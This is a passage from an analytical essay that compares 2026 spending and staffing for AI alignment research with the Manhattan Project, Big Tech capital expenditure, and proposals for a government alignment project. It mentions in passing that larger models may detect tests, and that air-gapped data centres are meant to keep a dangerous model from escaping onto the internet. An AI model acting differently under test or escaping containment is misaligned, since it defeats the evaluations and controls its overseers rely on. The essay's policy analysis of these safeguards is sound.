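| Accounts to the end of 1945 or 1946, as totals | 1.2 times |

The size of the gap depends most on which part of the Manhattan Project is counted. Most of the money went to factories, which have no obvious equivalent in alignment research. A measure of the whole national effort should include them, but a comparison of research budgets should leave them out, which makes the gap about a tenth as large.

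Uncertainty about alignment spending matters almost as much. Better disclosure, particularly by OpenAI and Google, could reduce it, but would not remove the part that comes from writers defining alignment differently.

Next, a writer who cares about purchasing power would adjust the spending for prices, while one who cares about the burden on the economy would compare it as a share of GDP.

Philanthropies expect to give between 2.6 and 8.4 times as much for AI safety as for alignment, but company spending is large enough that counting all philanthropic and company safety spending raises the total by a smaller factor. The low estimate rises from $0.7 billion to about $2.6 billion. The high estimate rises only from $6.8 billion to about $7.8 billion, because it already includes all of Anthropic's safety compute.

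These factors multiply. At any given level of alignment spending, the peak-year figure is 300 times the Los Alamos figure. A factor of about 15 comes from adjusting by GDP instead of prices and using the peak year instead of an average one, and a factor of about 20 comes from counting the whole project instead of one laboratory. A writer can therefore produce an alarming ratio by choosing the larger option each time, or make alignment look already well funded by choosing the smaller one, and each choice will look defensible by itself.

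### American spending and worldwide spending

The Manhattan Project figures cover US government spending, but the alignment figures include money from several countries. Counting only American alignment spending changes the total little, because most of the money is American. Even if every government and university grant were foreign, along with everything from Macroscopic, Astralis and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, removing that money would lower the alignment total by only about 7% on the low estimate and 3% on the high one.

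Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Its alignment work counts as American if judged by who pays for it, and as partly British if judged by where the researchers are. Who pays seems the better test for a comparison of spending.

The other approach is to use world GDP. Using it only for alignment would create a new mismatch, because the bomb would still be measured against the US economy. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so dividing worldwide alignment spending by world GDP would make its share about a quarter as large and widen the peak-year gap to between roughly 80 and 770 times.

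Measuring both as shares of world output is more consistent. The United States produced perhaps a third of the world's output in 1944, so the project's peak share of world GDP was around 0.14%. The gap would then be about a third wider than the one in the table, before adding what Britain and other countries spent on their own atomic research. Both corrections matter much less than the choice between counting the whole project and counting only its research.

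The two efforts differ much more in type of funder than in country. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, while companies and philanthropies pay for most alignment research. Governments and universities worldwide spend an estimated $20 million to $110 million a year on alignment. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of the $135 billion that matches the wartime peak. Comparing public money alone therefore gives a far larger gap than any in the table, but it leaves out most alignment research.

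### Alignment and AI capital spending

A more recent yardstick is capital spending, or money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of it for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the four companies' spending, put their combined plans at $720 billion to $740 billion as of the end of October.

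| Company | Plan in January 2026 ($ billion) | Plan in October 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| **Total** | **640 or more** | **720–740** |

Most of this has already been spent. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion in the first nine months, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, gives $207 billion for the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The figures differ slightly because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which are long-term rentals that work much like purchases.

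Taking $730 billion as the midpoint of the plans:

$0.7 billion ÷ $730 billion = 0.1%

$6.8 billion ÷ $730 billion = 0.9%

The four companies' capital spending is therefore between about 110 and 1,000 times worldwide alignment spending, or 365 times using the middle estimate of $2 billion a year for alignment. In October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, two and a half times that middle estimate, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

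These ratios overstate the gap between AI development and alignment, because some of the capital spending has little to do with AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion total for the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to other operations, such as shopping and delivery. Cloud data centres also run plenty of non-AI software.

Capital spending also buys things that last. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last from seven to 40 years. If all four companies bought the same mix and the data centres lasted 20 years on average, spreading the cost of the 2026 purchases evenly over their lifetimes would give about $92 billion a year, or 14 to 130 times alignment spending. Equipment bought in earlier years would add to that.

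Comparing alignment spending with capital spending helps show how the AI industry divides its money now, while comparing it with the Manhattan Project shows how it measures up to a large government programme of the past. One ratio can change without the other. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' capital spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027. If it does, and alignment spending stays at $2 billion, the ratio of alignment to capital spending will fall from 0.27% to 0.2%, while the ratio of alignment spending to the Manhattan Project in consumer prices will hardly change.

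Capital spending is also a poor guide to how companies divide their research. Soni reported that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety in its sample week, many times alignment's share of capital spending. Both figures can be right, because data centres serve customers as well as researchers. The 6% is more useful for judging one developer's priorities, and the capital figure for judging the scale of the whole build-up.

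Capital spending has passed Manhattan Project spending on every measure used here. In the third quarter, the four companies spent as much as the entire project cost, adjusted for consumer prices, about every 15 days. Their planned spending for the year equals 2.2% of US GDP, more than five times the project's wartime peak, although they are building some of the data centres abroad. These ratios alone do not show whether alignment research should therefore receive more funding.

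## How much research capacity did each sum buy?

The Manhattan Project's research budget paid for roughly 5,000 researcher-years (one researcher working full time for a year) over about three years. Alignment funding pays for roughly 1,000 in 2026. The wartime project therefore averaged less than twice as many researchers per year, a narrower gap than in most of the dollar comparisons. Both counts are rough, and the wartime one leaves out the builders and plant operators who made up most of the workforce.

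### Who worked on the bomb

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a declassified Army personnel report. The project's contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944. Less than two years earlier, the programme had existed mainly on paper. The contractors had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, though this total may count some people twice. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

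The totals are so much larger than the peak because people kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month, with three resignations for every dismissal. Turnover among operating staff at Oak Ridge averaged 6.6% a month. The number of hires is therefore a poor measure of the work done, because someone who left after a month counts as much as someone who stayed for three years.

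Construction employment peaked in early 1944, and roughly half of the project's workers were in construction, according to a later post that links to Wellerstein's article. Los Alamos barely shows on Wellerstein's graph, with "a couple thousand people at most". It had more than 2,500 staff at its wartime height, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, or about 2% of the project's peak workforce.

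In a comment under the article, Stan Norris copied the project's monthly spending from Hewlett and Anderson's history. Spending was highest in 1944, at $939 million. Dividing that by the peak workforce gives $7,500 per worker, or about $137,000 in 2025 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. The true average was higher, because employment was below its peak for most of the year. The per-worker figure includes materials, equipment and electricity as well as pay.

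**Scientists and engineers.** Wellerstein groups workers by site and by whether they worked in construction or operations. These figures don't show how many were scientists or engineers, but the research budget allows a rough estimate.

Los Alamos grew from almost nothing in early 1943 to about 2,500 people. If it averaged 1,500 over three years, its $74.1 million paid for 4,500 years of staff time. At the same cost per person, the project's whole research spending of $171 million paid for about 10,400 years. Laboratories also need machinists, clerks and guards, so suppose that half of the staff were scientists and engineers:

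10,400 × ½ = 5,200 researcher-years

The average of 1,500 and the share of one half are assumptions. The total would be 2,600 if a quarter of the staff were researchers and 7,800 if three-quarters were. These figures leave out engineers who solved technical problems at the factories.

### How many people work on alignment?

A public count from 2025 estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, at 67 organisations, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. It covers AI companies as well as independent groups. Its author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then guessed how many people worked there full time. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate there would be about 730 in 2026.

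That is probably too low. The author's 2022 count missed people who were already in the field, and one reader inferred from the size of the revisions that the new count might need to be 50% to 100% higher. The author also admitted that large companies may have many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

A list of dedicated organisations also leaves out university researchers. In a separate tally of 954 AI safety papers from 2026, only 150 were matched to an organisation or funder on the tally's list. An AI sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the classification is imprecise, but a lot of research evidently comes from people a list of dedicated organisations would miss. Many of them presumably spend only part of their time on safety.

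Olson (2026) tried to count safety staff inside companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI gave her no figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The search found 373 safety staff, including 119 at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 people, according to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

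| Group | Full-time people | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, in and outside companies | About 600 | 2025 | Staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, with some guessing |
| Non-technical AI safety | About 500 | 2025 | Same |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | 373 | March 2026 | Automated search of public sources |

Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and even people who had taken part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, so some of the 373 would not count as alignment researchers. But it could only find people whose work was visible online, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" its true number, though none of the three companies gave an alternative figure.

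A reasonable range for 2026 is 700 to 1,500 full-time technical researchers, with 1,000 as a middle figure. The low end is near the 2025 count plus a year's growth, and the high end is about double the low end. The range includes people who work on evaluation, so fewer do alignment research in the narrow sense.

The comparison depends as much on which wartime workforce is used as it did on which wartime budget was used. The Manhattan Project's peak employment was 125 times the middle figure for the alignment workforce. Los Alamos's peak staff was only two and a half times that figure, and many of them were not researchers.

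### Cost per researcher-year

The Manhattan Project's whole budget came to more than three times as much per researcher-year as alignment funders spend now. Without the factories, it came to less than a third of what they spend. The wartime figures below are converted to 2025 dollars using consumer prices, and the alignment figures use the middle estimate of $2 billion a year.

| Costs counted | Manhattan Project | Alignment, 2026 |
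|---|---|---|
| All costs | $35 billion ÷ 5,200 = $6.7 million | $2 billion ÷ 1,000 = $2 million |
| Research costs only | $3.1 billion ÷ 5,200 = $0.6 million | $2 billion ÷ 1,000 = $2 million |
| Research costs without companies' compute | $0.6 million | $0.6 billion ÷ 1,000 = $0.6 million |

The alignment figure is the same in the first two rows because alignment has no factory costs to remove. In the last row, the alignment figure includes only grants and company salaries, and the two costs are equal. The match is partly luck, since the figures rest on many guesses, but it suggests that most of the present difference in research costs comes from compute.

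The ranking in the first row is less certain than the one in the second. At the high estimate of alignment spending, $6.8 billion, alignment costs $6.8 million per researcher-year, about the same as the whole Manhattan Project. At the low estimate, $0.7 billion, it costs $0.7 million, still slightly more than wartime research. The wartime figures could also be wrong by a factor of two. If a quarter of the laboratory staff were researchers, the figures rise to about $13 million for the whole project and $1.2 million for research. Adjusting for factory pay instead of consumer prices raises the original wartime figures by more than half, to about $10.6 million and $0.95 million, but does not change either ranking.

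Alignment spending per person also differs greatly between companies and other organizations. Funders outside companies committed an estimated $90 million to $325 million to alignment in 2025. If 500 of that year's 600 technical staff worked outside companies, that comes to between $180,000 and $650,000 per person. McAleese's figure of $300,000 falls within that range.

Inside companies, compute alone costs far more than that. The middle estimate includes $1.4 billion a year of safety compute, or $3.8 million for each of the 373 people Glass.ai found. Even if the true number of staff were 1,000, compute would cost $1.4 million per person. A dollar given to an independent group therefore probably adds several times as many researcher-years as a dollar spent by a company, though each independent researcher has much less compute.

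### Pay

Los Alamos was cheap to run by the standards of AI companies. Half of its $74.1 million went on operations, or about $8,200 for each of its 4,500 person-years of staff time ($150,000 in 2025 dollars). That had to cover supplies and other running costs as well as wages, so average pay must have been lower.

In October 2026 the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo looked at job advertisements for AI safety staff (*성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*). Anthropic was offering alignment researchers $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a researcher to work on reducing extreme risks. The bottom of Anthropic's range is more than twice Los Alamos's total running costs per person.

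The wartime figure is already adjusted for inflation, so inflation explains none of this difference. Part of it comes from the general rise in real wages, but pay at AI companies has also moved far ahead of ordinary pay. A factory worker on $29 an hour now earns about $58,000 for 2,000 hours, a sixth of the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement. In 1944 a factory worker earned about $2,000 for the same hours, roughly a quarter of the running cost per person at Los Alamos.

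Shares can add more to a person's pay than salary does. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Divided among the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September, that is about $415,000 each for six months. This is an accounting charge rather than cash, and the average is a poor guide to what a typical researcher received. Stock pay on this scale still shows why a university or nonprofit may struggle to hire from the same pool of people.

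The wartime government had other ways to get technical staff. Through its Special Engineer Detachment, the Army assigned soldiers with scientific or technical training to the project at military pay. Wellerstein's employment graph covers contractors' workers, so it probably omits these soldiers. Civilians of military age also had a reason to stay. Wellerstein points out that the government could draft them unless their work made them irreplaceable, and that even young scientists at Los Alamos needed deferrals. An alignment researcher today can leave for a capability team that makes a better offer.

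### Compute

Computing is usually an AI company's biggest expense. Epoch AI broke down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts for their share sales in January 2026.

| Cost ($ million) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
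| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, with other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included above | 86 | 48 |
| **Total** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| **Compute as share of total** | **70%** | **57%** | **62%** |

Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* notes that compute exceeds half of costs despite some of the highest pay in the technology industry. Its figures for Anthropic came from press reports of the company's projections, and Anthropic's later filing gives a lower share. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of over $8 billion, so costs were at least $12.6 billion. Compute and infrastructure took $7.3 billion of that, or about 58%. For the first half of 2026, Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating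 loss of $693 million, and compute and infrastructure costs of almost $9 billion, or about 53% of total costs.

The ratio of research compute to staff spending is a better guide to the cost of research because it excludes the compute used to serve customers. MiniMax spent about $3.00 on research compute for every dollar it spent on staff, and Z.ai spent about $2.50. Research compute was therefore 75% of MiniMax's total spending on research compute and staff, and 72% of Z.ai's. These shares would be higher if they excluded staff who do no research, such as sales teams. In the middle estimate for alignment, compute makes up a similar share, at $1.4 billion of the $2 billion, or 70%.

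Most research compute goes on trying things out. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. A lone researcher can easily use a lot of compute this way, and AI agents add to the spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in October 2026.

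The cost per researcher-year inside companies is probably still rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first six months of the year. If safety's share of that spending stayed the same, its compute budget was more than double the quarterly average for the first half of the year, while the number of safety researchers almost certainly did not double.

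### A team of ten

Suppose a team of ten alignment researchers is testing whether a new training method makes models more honest. At $300,000 per researcher, including overheads, the team costs $3 million a year.

With little compute, the researchers could try the method on a small model that anyone can download. If computing costs a tenth as much as staff, the whole project costs $3.3 million a year. They might learn that the method works on that model, but it could fail on a larger one, which may be better at detecting tests.

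To check, they would need to train one large model with the method and one without it, then repeat the experiment with different settings to rule out chance. A team that spent as much on compute relative to staff as MiniMax or Z.ai would need another $7.5 million to $9 million a year. Those companies mainly do capability research, which tends to use more compute, but Anthropic's spending on safety suggests even higher costs. If 5% to 10% of its staff work on alignment, its $0.7 billion of safety compute comes to $1.3 million to $2.6 million per person.

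| Yearly cost of ten researchers ($ million) | Staff | Compute | Total | Per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Same ratio as MiniMax or Z.ai | 3 | 7.5–9 | 10.5–12 | 1.05–1.2 |
| Anthropic's estimated rate for safety | 3 | 13–26 | 16–29 | 1.6–2.9 |

With $12 million a year, a funder could support 36 researchers who use little compute or ten who use a lot. Which group is more useful depends on the research. Thirty-six people with small models may never find out whether a method works on the strongest ones. But someone developing a mathematical theory or studying the internal workings of one finished model might gain little from a budget for large training runs.

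At these prices, the middle estimate of $2 billion would pay for about 6,000 researchers with little compute, or 700 to 1,250 at Anthropic's estimated rate. Headcount alone is therefore as poor a measure of research capacity as budget alone.

### What money and headcount leave out

**Access to models.** Outside researchers can study the strongest models only as far as the developers allow. They may be able to send a model questions but not inspect its internal workings or change its training. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These arrangements could make a few researchers much more useful without adding more researchers, but they are for checking the companies'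 systems and safeguards, so they do not help most alignment researchers. The scientists at Los Alamos similarly depended on the project's own factories, their only source of enough plutonium and uranium-235 for a bomb.

**Quality of researchers.** A small group can produce far more than its size would suggest. According to Olson's column, a core team of roughly a dozen, at a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which earned its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of the 84-page document on how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Each of these people counts the same as a new recruit in a headcount. The Manhattan Project attracted unusually good scientists partly because of its leaders' reputations. In an interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Robert Christy said he would have followed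 Oppenheimer "to the ends of the earth".

**Research direction.** Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches will still work on much more capable models, so some of the 1,000 researcher-years spent each year may be wasted. Manhattan Project scientists could find out sooner whether an approach worked. In 1944, Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around a different bomb design after measurements showed that the simpler one would not work with plutonium.

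**Sharing results.** Ten groups that cannot read each other's work may run the same failed experiment ten times. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Groves also worried about leaks and restricted most workers to the information they needed for their own jobs, although Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists inside Los Alamos discuss their work much more freely.

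## Does the comparison show that a large alignment project is affordable?

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that the United States could pay for a much larger alignment effort, but weak evidence that Congress would vote for one. In 1944, the project's peak year, the country spent 0.41% of its output on the bomb while also fighting a world war. Output per person is now about four times as large after inflation, so giving up the same share should hurt less. The same share today would be $135 billion a year, while worldwide alignment spending is about $2 billion. If American taxpayers alone paid for ten times that worldwide spending, the $20 billion a year would be about 0.06% of GDP, or a seventh of the 1944 share.

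"Affordable" here means only that the country could pay for the project without serious harm to the rest of the economy. The money would still have to come from taxes, borrowing or other programmes.

### Hammond's proposal

Samuel Hammond made this argument in a Politico essay in May 2023 and expanded on it for the Foundation for American Innovation a week later. He wanted the leaders of the main AI companies to disclose their plans to the government in confidence, and he wanted the law to compel them to work together on alignment. The government would build data centres with no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet, and companies would have to do their riskiest training there. The project would also let outside scientists study the insides of large models and give the government its own computers for training models on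 sensitive data.

Much of the research would be interpretability, which Hammond considered labour-intensive and short of researchers with access to large models. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 of them accounted for at least 80% of their neuron's behaviour.

Hammond asked for less than the $24 billion he gave as the bomb's cost. He thought "several billion dollars" would be enough to train models well beyond what companies could justify commercially, and so reveal dangerous abilities years before they reached the market. For scale, he put the training cost of GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, and noted that unemployment insurance fraud during the Covid pandemic had cost six times as much as the Manhattan Project.

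The fraud figure supports Hammond's case better than the Manhattan Project does. A government that can lose about $144 billion to fraud and carry on can evidently afford $5 billion, and this would be true even if the Manhattan Project had never happened. Hammond admitted that the analogy was imperfect. He used it mainly to argue against pausing work on more powerful models, because the wartime project had tried to master a dangerous technology rather than slow it down. He also accepted some risk that his project would produce a superintelligence, a possible harm that a budget would not include.

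### What the money would buy in 2026

Several billion dollars would no longer put a government ahead of the companies. Prices for individual training runs are hard to find, but Berg and Ho give a formula for converting money into computing, based on 2025 prices for the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. They assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware and that each dollar of hardware performs 22 billion operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second. A training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips average 40% of their theoretical speed, which doubles if they use less precise numbers. For $24 billion:

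$24 billion × 80% × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 40% × 2 = 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations

Berg and Ho expect each dollar to buy 30% more computing every year. The table applies that rate backwards to 2023 and forwards to 2026. Its 2026 column also assumes that the largest training run grew fourfold in a year, a rate Epoch AI had examined earlier. The actual figure could be quite different.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
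|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (10²⁵ operations) | 2.1 (GPT-4) | 40 (Grok 3) | 160 (assumed) |
| Run possible with $24 billion of equipment (10²⁵ operations) | 173 | 292 | 380 |
| Second row divided by first | 82 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Equipment for a run 16 times the largest | $5 billion | $53 billion | $162 billion |

If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a run 16 times their size is about two years ahead of what companies are doing. The equipment for such a run would have cost around $5 billion in 2023, so Hammond's "several billion" was reasonable then. In 2026 it would cost about $160 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. That would be a large expense, but the country could still afford it by the wartime standard, especially if it spread the purchases over two or three years.

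These are prices for buying the equipment, which a government could use again for later runs. A single run uses up only part of its value. Hammond's upper limit of $200 million for GPT-4 gives another way to estimate the price of a run. On the table's assumptions, the largest run of 2026 needs 76 times as much computing as GPT-4, and each operation costs a little less than half as much, so the run costs about 35 times as much:

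$200 million × 35 = $7 billion

At $7 billion per training run, $24 billion would pay for three runs, compared with 120 runs the size of GPT-4's in 2023. The $7 billion estimate is probably too high because it starts from an upper limit. In 2024, the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million in total.

The same assumptions give a price for a data centre. At 22 billion operations per second per dollar, an H100 and its share of the server cost about $45,000. If a fifth of a $24 billion budget went to other costs, the rest would buy roughly 420,000 of them. Berg and Ho put the power use of an eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts and add a tenth for cooling and other overheads, so the site would draw just under 600 megawatts and cost about $40 billion per gigawatt. This is a 2025 price for a chip that was already a few years old, and newer chips will change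 both the cost and the power use.

Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar loss of buying power. In the first half of 2026, the company spent at an annual rate of about $12 billion on compute for everything except serving customers, so $24 billion would have covered two years of that spending. Its total compute bill for the third quarter was nearly $10 billion. If the same share went to uses other than serving customers, $24 billion would have covered about eleven months.

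The sum is still large for alignment research. Spread over four years, $24 billion is $6 billion a year, three times the middle estimate for all alignment spending worldwide. Interpretability researchers mostly study existing models, so a government could pay for that part of Hammond's plan without outspending the companies. It would need the companies' permission, or a law, to obtain the models.

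### The wartime share as a ceiling

Other writers have used the Manhattan Project to judge the most that anyone might conceivably spend on AI. Berg and Ho did this in July 2025, when 0.4% of GDP was $122 billion. They also considered $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, which is what NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme. (The Apollo programme alone peaked at about 0.4%.)

They used the NASA figure to estimate what a national project could train. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, with computing getting cheaper each year, would pay for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The Manhattan Project's share would pay for half as much. As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the government gathered most of the country's AI chips into one project. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled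 on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the generating capacity might cost only about $8 billion.

Part of the gain would come from merging companies' computers rather than from extra money. Berg and Ho estimate that merging alone would bring the largest runs forward by about a year. They do not recommend or predict such a project, and they warn that a sudden rise in demand could raise chip prices. Developers also need time for smaller experiments before a very large run, whatever the budget.

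In 2022, Scott Alexander used the Manhattan Project's share of GDP to test a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Scene Wiki's *Manhattan Project*, an archive page on his blog, reproduces the passage. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that, which Alexander took to mean about $100 billion by 2040. He pointed out that the United States had spent about 0.5% of its GDP on the bomb at the project's height, a share equal to $100 billion in 2022. He thought Google and perhaps a few billionaires could afford such a training run by 2040.

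Alexander was more cautious when he adjusted Cotra's model. She had assumed that somebody might eventually spend 1% of a country's GDP on training AI. That sounded high to him, so he cut it to 0.1%, a fifth of the share he gave for the Manhattan Project. Together with several other changes, this moved the model's median date for human-level AI from 2052 to about 2065.

Private capital spending has since passed all these levels.

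| Yearly spending | Share of US GDP | With GDP of $33 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's limit for training AI | 0.1% | $33 billion |
| Manhattan Project's peak, as used by Berg and Ho | 0.4% | $132 billion |
| Manhattan Project's peak, as used by Alexander | 0.5% | $165 billion |
| NASA's peak | 0.8% | $264 billion |
| Cotra's limit for training AI | 1% | $330 billion |
| Capital spending planned by four companies for 2026 | 2.2% | $730 billion |

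Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each plan to spend more in 2026 than the $122 billion that Berg and Ho gave for a national project at the Manhattan Project's peak level of spending. Amazon's cloud business alone would exceed that figure if it takes the same share of the company's spending for the year as it did in the third quarter. The investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, had earlier put AI infrastructure at 1.6% of GDP, against 0.9% for the Manhattan Project. His 0.9% appears to be the project's whole cost divided by a single year's GDP, so AI's lead over the wartime peak was wider than in his table.

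The four companies are paying for more than training, the cost Alexander and Cotra were writing about, so this doesn't mean that anyone has spent $730 billion on training. The companies' spending still shows that a government's biggest projects are a poor guide to what companies will invest. Companies expect to earn the money back, but a government paying for alignment research mostly would not. The boom is therefore evidence that the economy can supply chips and buildings on this scale, but not that anyone will pay for them without expecting a profit.

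### Ability to pay and willingness to pay

The US government started building the bomb without agreeing in advance to spend $2 billion on it. The estimate Roosevelt received in December 1942 was about a fifth of that. In February 1944, War Department officials told a few House leaders about the bomb and the money it needed, but most members of Congress voted for the funds without knowing their purpose. The country was at war, and secrecy let the project avoid the usual budget arguments. A government asking for $20 billion for alignment today would have to say what the money was for, and opponents could criticize every overrun.

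In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner still expects the government to come to see AI as a national security threat too great to ignore, as it did with the atomic bomb. He points out that officials did not take Szilard's early warnings seriously and changed their minds only after experimental results had convinced most scientists that a bomb was possible. If he is right about AI, willingness to spend could change within a few years. But alignment does not have a nameable product or an enemy who might build it first, as the bomb did in 1942.

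American politicians became more worried about AI in the autumn of 2026, but they mostly proposed rules. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes plans for a new regulator, for "kill switches" to shut down dangerous systems, and for developers to test their models with government experts. None of these is a large research budget. According to the article, there was little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass even the rules. That autumn, President Trump also called fears of a superintelligence that threatens humanity a hoax and promised not to hinder the industry, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*.

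The November elections improved the odds somewhat. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 senators and up to 40 representatives would have to join the Democrats. Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if the rules slow AI down. But rules cost taxpayers little, and the same people might answer differently if asked to pay for research.

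One reply is that Congress has passed large programmes without a war. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, more than twice Hammond's figure for the Manhattan Project. Fear of dependence on Asian factories and the promise of jobs at home helped it win votes from both parties. The Act is strong evidence that spending on this scale does not require a war, but weaker evidence that Congress would fund alignment, because alignment research would not bring factories to senators' home states.

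A more recent example comes closer to the size of Hammond's request. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that in July 2026 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up scientific research. It covers 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each. Some of the money may have moved from other research. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that on the day of the announcement the president's senior science adviser said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Either way, the government committed several billion dollars to AI in peacetime, though for using AI rather than aligning it.

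The $500 billion Stargate project is a worse example because private companies were to pay for the data centres. Fortune (2025) describes it as an investment that the Trump administration announced, and the president did present the plan at the White House.

### The same precedent for other projects

If the bomb's cost shows that the country can afford an alignment project, it shows the same for any other project of that size. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) found that somebody called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes that included cancer, AIDS and solar power. The country could afford any one of them, but ten, each spending at the Manhattan Project's wartime peak rate, would take 4% of GDP. A government would have to choose among them, and the precedent doesn't show which to choose.

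The most important competing use for the money is building powerful AI. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence before China did. MeriTalk notes that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission wanted Congress to let agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the work its highest priority rating for supplies, much as Groves had secured for his factories. It did not say how much the programme should cost. Anyone defending it could cite the same 0.4% of GDP and Berg and Ho's estimate of how large a model the money would train, but there is no comparable formula for how much progress on alignment the money would buy.

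Some proposals combine AI safety with keeping a technological lead. *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, called for a Manhattan Project that would make AI reliably serve American interests while keeping the country's lead. It claimed in support that $200 billion was spent on training AI models in 2024. That looks far too high, since OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research compute that year, and it may be a figure for AI investment in general. A programme with both aims could spend nearly all its money on keeping the lead and still be called a safety project.

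A race to build superintelligence could also carry risks that don't appear in the budget. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his co-authors argued in a 2025 paper, quoted by Fortune, that rivals would respond if one country pursued a decisive advantage, and might take hostile measures to stop it. They were criticising a project to build superintelligence, not one to study alignment. But the Chinese government might find it hard to tell Hammond's alignment project from an attempt to build superintelligence, since his project would also have the American government training the world's most powerful models in secret, sealed-off data centres.

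## Does the gap show that alignment is underfunded?

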